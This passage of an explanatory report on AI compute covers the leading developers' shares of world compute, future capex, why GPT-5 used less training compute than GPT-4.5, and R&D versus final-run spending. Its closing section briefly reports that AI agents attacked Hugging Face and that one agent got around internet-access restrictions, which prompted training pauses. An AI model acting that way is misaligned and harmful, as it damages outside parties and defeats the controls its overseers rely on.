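| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total of 16 million, which assumes that chips start work one quarter after their sale. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were running and the five used about half.

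Much of the computing power that the leading AI developers don't use goes to smaller developers and to uses such as recommending videos and advertisements. The leaders can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share, as OpenAI did when it quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold each year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If newly sold compute keeps growing only 2.5-fold each year, they will sooner reach the point where there is little share left to take.

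After that, the leaders could grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining growth of 4 times a year would require capex to grow about 2.7 times a year, even with chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year. Capex would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop at that point, because flat capex would still add chips for years.

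### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, twice the compute of Grok 4.

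Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in training compute to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In post-training, developers improve its behavior, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could use a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance. For example, it might cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

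OpenAI could have used the new post-training methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required many slow and expensive experiments and more high-quality training tasks than it had. It was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models had been better at coding. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

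Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending on research and development rose by a factor of 1.8, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its main model shrank.

Epoch AI expects the trend to resume, because post-training cannot keep growing so quickly without using most of the budget. By one estimate, post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and any further tripling would nearly triple the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but disclosed so little about its training that outsiders cannot easily check the forecast.

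### Is the final run still the right quantity to extrapolate?

Even before GPT-5, the largest training runs were no longer clearly producing the best models. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Some models did use much more compute, but they did not clearly outperform the best models that used less. Forecasts of AI capabilities based on the size of the largest run may therefore track the wrong models.

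The cost of a final run depends on the developer's total compute bill, the share of that bill that goes to R&D, and the run's share of R&D compute. In logarithms:

growth in run cost = growth in compute bill + growth in R&D share + growth in run's share of R&D

Neither share can exceed 100%, so over a long period the cost of a run can grow no faster than the bill. Over a few years, the shares can rise or fall and move the cost of a run off its trend, as the third term did with GPT-5.

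The share of compute going to R&D has moved in opposite directions at the two developers with the best data. At OpenAI it fell to roughly half in 2025, as serving users took more. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use took at least 52% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. Serving paying customers took at most 27% in the later period, down from 44%. Anthropic said it had more demand than it could serve, so the customer share might have been higher with more chips.

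Demand from users could still take compute away from training. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the world's chips could process was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold. However, chips' capacity to serve users has grown faster than their raw computing power. For AI agents that carry out long tasks, Epoch AI reports that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Developers can therefore serve many more users without a matching cut in training.

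Only a few companies have disclosed enough to estimate what share of their R&D compute spending goes to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share from the known training runs of three developers. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

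Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Applying the full range to that figure gives $0.6–1.3 billion for final runs in those six months. This estimate is very rough and may cover several models, but it suggests that the company could afford a final run costing $1 billion.

R&D compute is a better quantity to extrapolate than the final training run's compute when forecasting spending. It changes less when developers find a better training method, and companies that go public disclose figures close to it. The final run's compute is still useful for comparing individual models and for rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute, but it is becoming less clear what to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, for example, it is debatable whether the large model's compute counts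 towards the smaller model's total.

### Pauses for safety reasons

In 2026, developers also stopped some training even though they could afford to continue. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

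Such short pauses barely affect the trend. If training compute grows fivefold each year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% below the line, far less than the error in any estimate of a single run's compute. OpenAI's work also does not seem to have stopped for long after September, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, published on November 17.

A longer slowdown would probably need several developers to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally. If developers did agree, the largest training run could fall well below its trend while the data centers they had already ordered kept opening.
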